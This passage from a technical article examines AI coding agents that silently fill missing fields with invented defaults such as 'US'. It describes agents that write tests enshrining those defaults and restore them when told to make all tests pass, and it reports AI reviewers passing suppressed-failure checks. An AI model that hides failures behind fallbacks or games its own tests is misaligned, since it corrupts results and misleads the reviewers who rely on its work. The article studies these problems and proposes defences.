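The agent's version fails eight of the nine runs. The reviewed version fails two, those with a null or empty country. Two more lines after the country lookup fix both:

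```python
        if not country:
            raise ValueError("order without a country")
```

Testing for a falsy value is safe here because no real country has a falsy value. A Pydantic schema that lists the permitted countries and checks each order on arrival would also work.

A record with twelve fields needs 36 runs, which usually take a few seconds. The test damages one field at a time, so it misses a default that applies only when two fields are missing. For example, a program might use the billing country if there is no shipping country, and `"US"` if there is neither. Testing every pair of fields would take another 594 runs, which is still practical for a function this quick.

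The same test should cover values that don't come from a record, such as environment variables and replies from outside services. For a service, the damaged inputs should include an error message in place of the expected reply.

### Tests that the same agent wrote

An agent that writes both the function and its tests may treat the default as the correct result:

```python
def test_missing_country_defaults_to_us():
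    assert sales_by_country([{"price": 50}], {}) == {"US": 50.0}
```

This test passes with the agent's version. It also suggests to the reviewer that somebody considered missing countries and chose this behaviour. If a programmer later removes the default, the test fails, and an agent told to make all the tests pass may put `"US"` back.

OpenAI's GPT-6 guide includes a prompt that discourages tests that mirror the implementation, but it applies only to small, reversible changes and is meant to save effort. For required fields, the expected test results should come from the contract. A person can write the short `ALLOWED` table before the agent starts, and the team can forbid the agent to edit the file containing it. A reviewer should also search new tests for the default values found in the diff.

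Counting tests for errors doesn't catch tests that expect an invented value. One check in Parris's AIRA scanner looks for code whose tests cover successful runs better than failures, and it produced 563 findings in his company audit. But a test that sends an order without a country and expects `"US"` does cover the failure, even though it expects the wrong result.

### AI reviewers

A second AI system can review the code. Anthropic's *PR Review Toolkit* is an add-on for Claude Code with six review agents. One of them, Silent Failure Hunter, looks for hidden errors and inadequate logging. GitHub user monkey1sai reproduces its instructions in *claude-agent-pr-review-toolkit-silent-failure-hunter*. Under these instructions, the agent looks for default values used on failure and null coalescing that might hide an error. For each fallback, it must check whether the user requested it or the specification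 documents it, which is close to asking for the contract. Unlike Parris's scanner, it rates an unjustified fallback as high severity.

The instructions don't mention dictionary lookups, and an agent that searches for error handling may miss `order.get("country", "US")` because it raises no error. The instructions do tell the agent to flag code that returns a null or a default after an error without logging the error, but a programmer could resolve that by adding a log entry and leaving the invented value in place. A team that uses this agent should ask it to check lookups with defaults and should give it the schema.

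Parris asked a language model, MiniMax-M2, to review three files from a company system using the same checks as his scanner. The model passed most of what the scanner had failed.

| File | Checks the scanner failed | How many of those the model passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `critic_infrastructure.py` | 7 | 2 |
| `deliberation.py` | 7 | 7 |
| `startup.py` | 8 | 8 |

Across the three files, the model passed 17 of 22 checks. According to Parris, it consistently passed the checks for swallowed exceptions and scattered fallbacks, which are among the most relevant to invented data. He suggests that AI reviewers suppress failures the same way AI programmers do.

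The evidence for that is thin, and Parris calls the comparison exploratory. It used one model, and he reports no independent check of the scanner's findings, so some of the 17 disagreements could be false alarms from the scanner. An experienced programmer could settle how many of the 22 findings were real by judging them without knowing which tool had reported them. Parris also ran both tools on the whole repository. The scanner reported 3,297 findings and the model none, but the prompt was too long and the model received only part of it.

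Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives a contrasting example. Its AI reviewer examined a change to the encryption code of TrueNAS, a storage system, and found an older bug nearby that silently wiped a cache of encryption keys at every sync. So an AI reviewer can find a silent failure that nobody asked about. But Anthropic sells the reviewer and chose the example, which doesn't show how many such failures the reviewer misses.

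An AI reviewer is more useful if a person can check whether its work is complete. A team can ask it for a table of defaults rather than a verdict on whether the code is safe. Each default gets one row with the line, the field and the part of the contract that permits it. The search command found five lines in the sales function, so a table that leaves out any of them is incomplete. Any default with an empty contract cell still needs a decision.

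### Counting defaults in production

A default that passed the review can become false later if the data changes. The program should therefore count how often it uses each default, which takes a few lines:

```python
from collections import Counter

defaults_used = Counter()

def get_counted(record, field, default):
    if field in record:
        return record[field]
    defaults_used[field, record.get("supplier")] += 1
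    return default
```

The sales function would then call `get_counted(order, "discount", 0)`. The tally on line 9 doesn't need a counter because it uses its default once per country, no matter what the data contain.

Suppose the shop handles 10,000 orders a day and 80% of them have no discount, so the program uses the default about 8,000 times. If the ordering system renames the discount field, the count jumps to 10,000. Without the counter, the report would show every sale at full price, and the accountant would see only unusually high revenue.

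A total can hide a change in one supplier's orders. If a supplier with 300 of those orders renames the field, its count rises from about 240 to 300, but the total rises only from 8,000 to 8,060. If orders are independent, the total has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 40, so an extra 60 would look like ordinary variation. The supplier's count has a standard deviation of about 7, so an extra 60 there would be unmistakable. The function above therefore counts each supplier separately.

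Sales promotions and holidays make real counts vary more than this calculation allows, so the team should base the alert on the range of counts from the past few weeks, and should also set an alert for a sudden fall. If the count drops from 8,000 to zero, every order may really have a discount, but more likely, somebody has added a program earlier in the chain that fills in the 0. The sales function then finds a discount value in every order, and its counter stays at zero even if a supplier renames the field.
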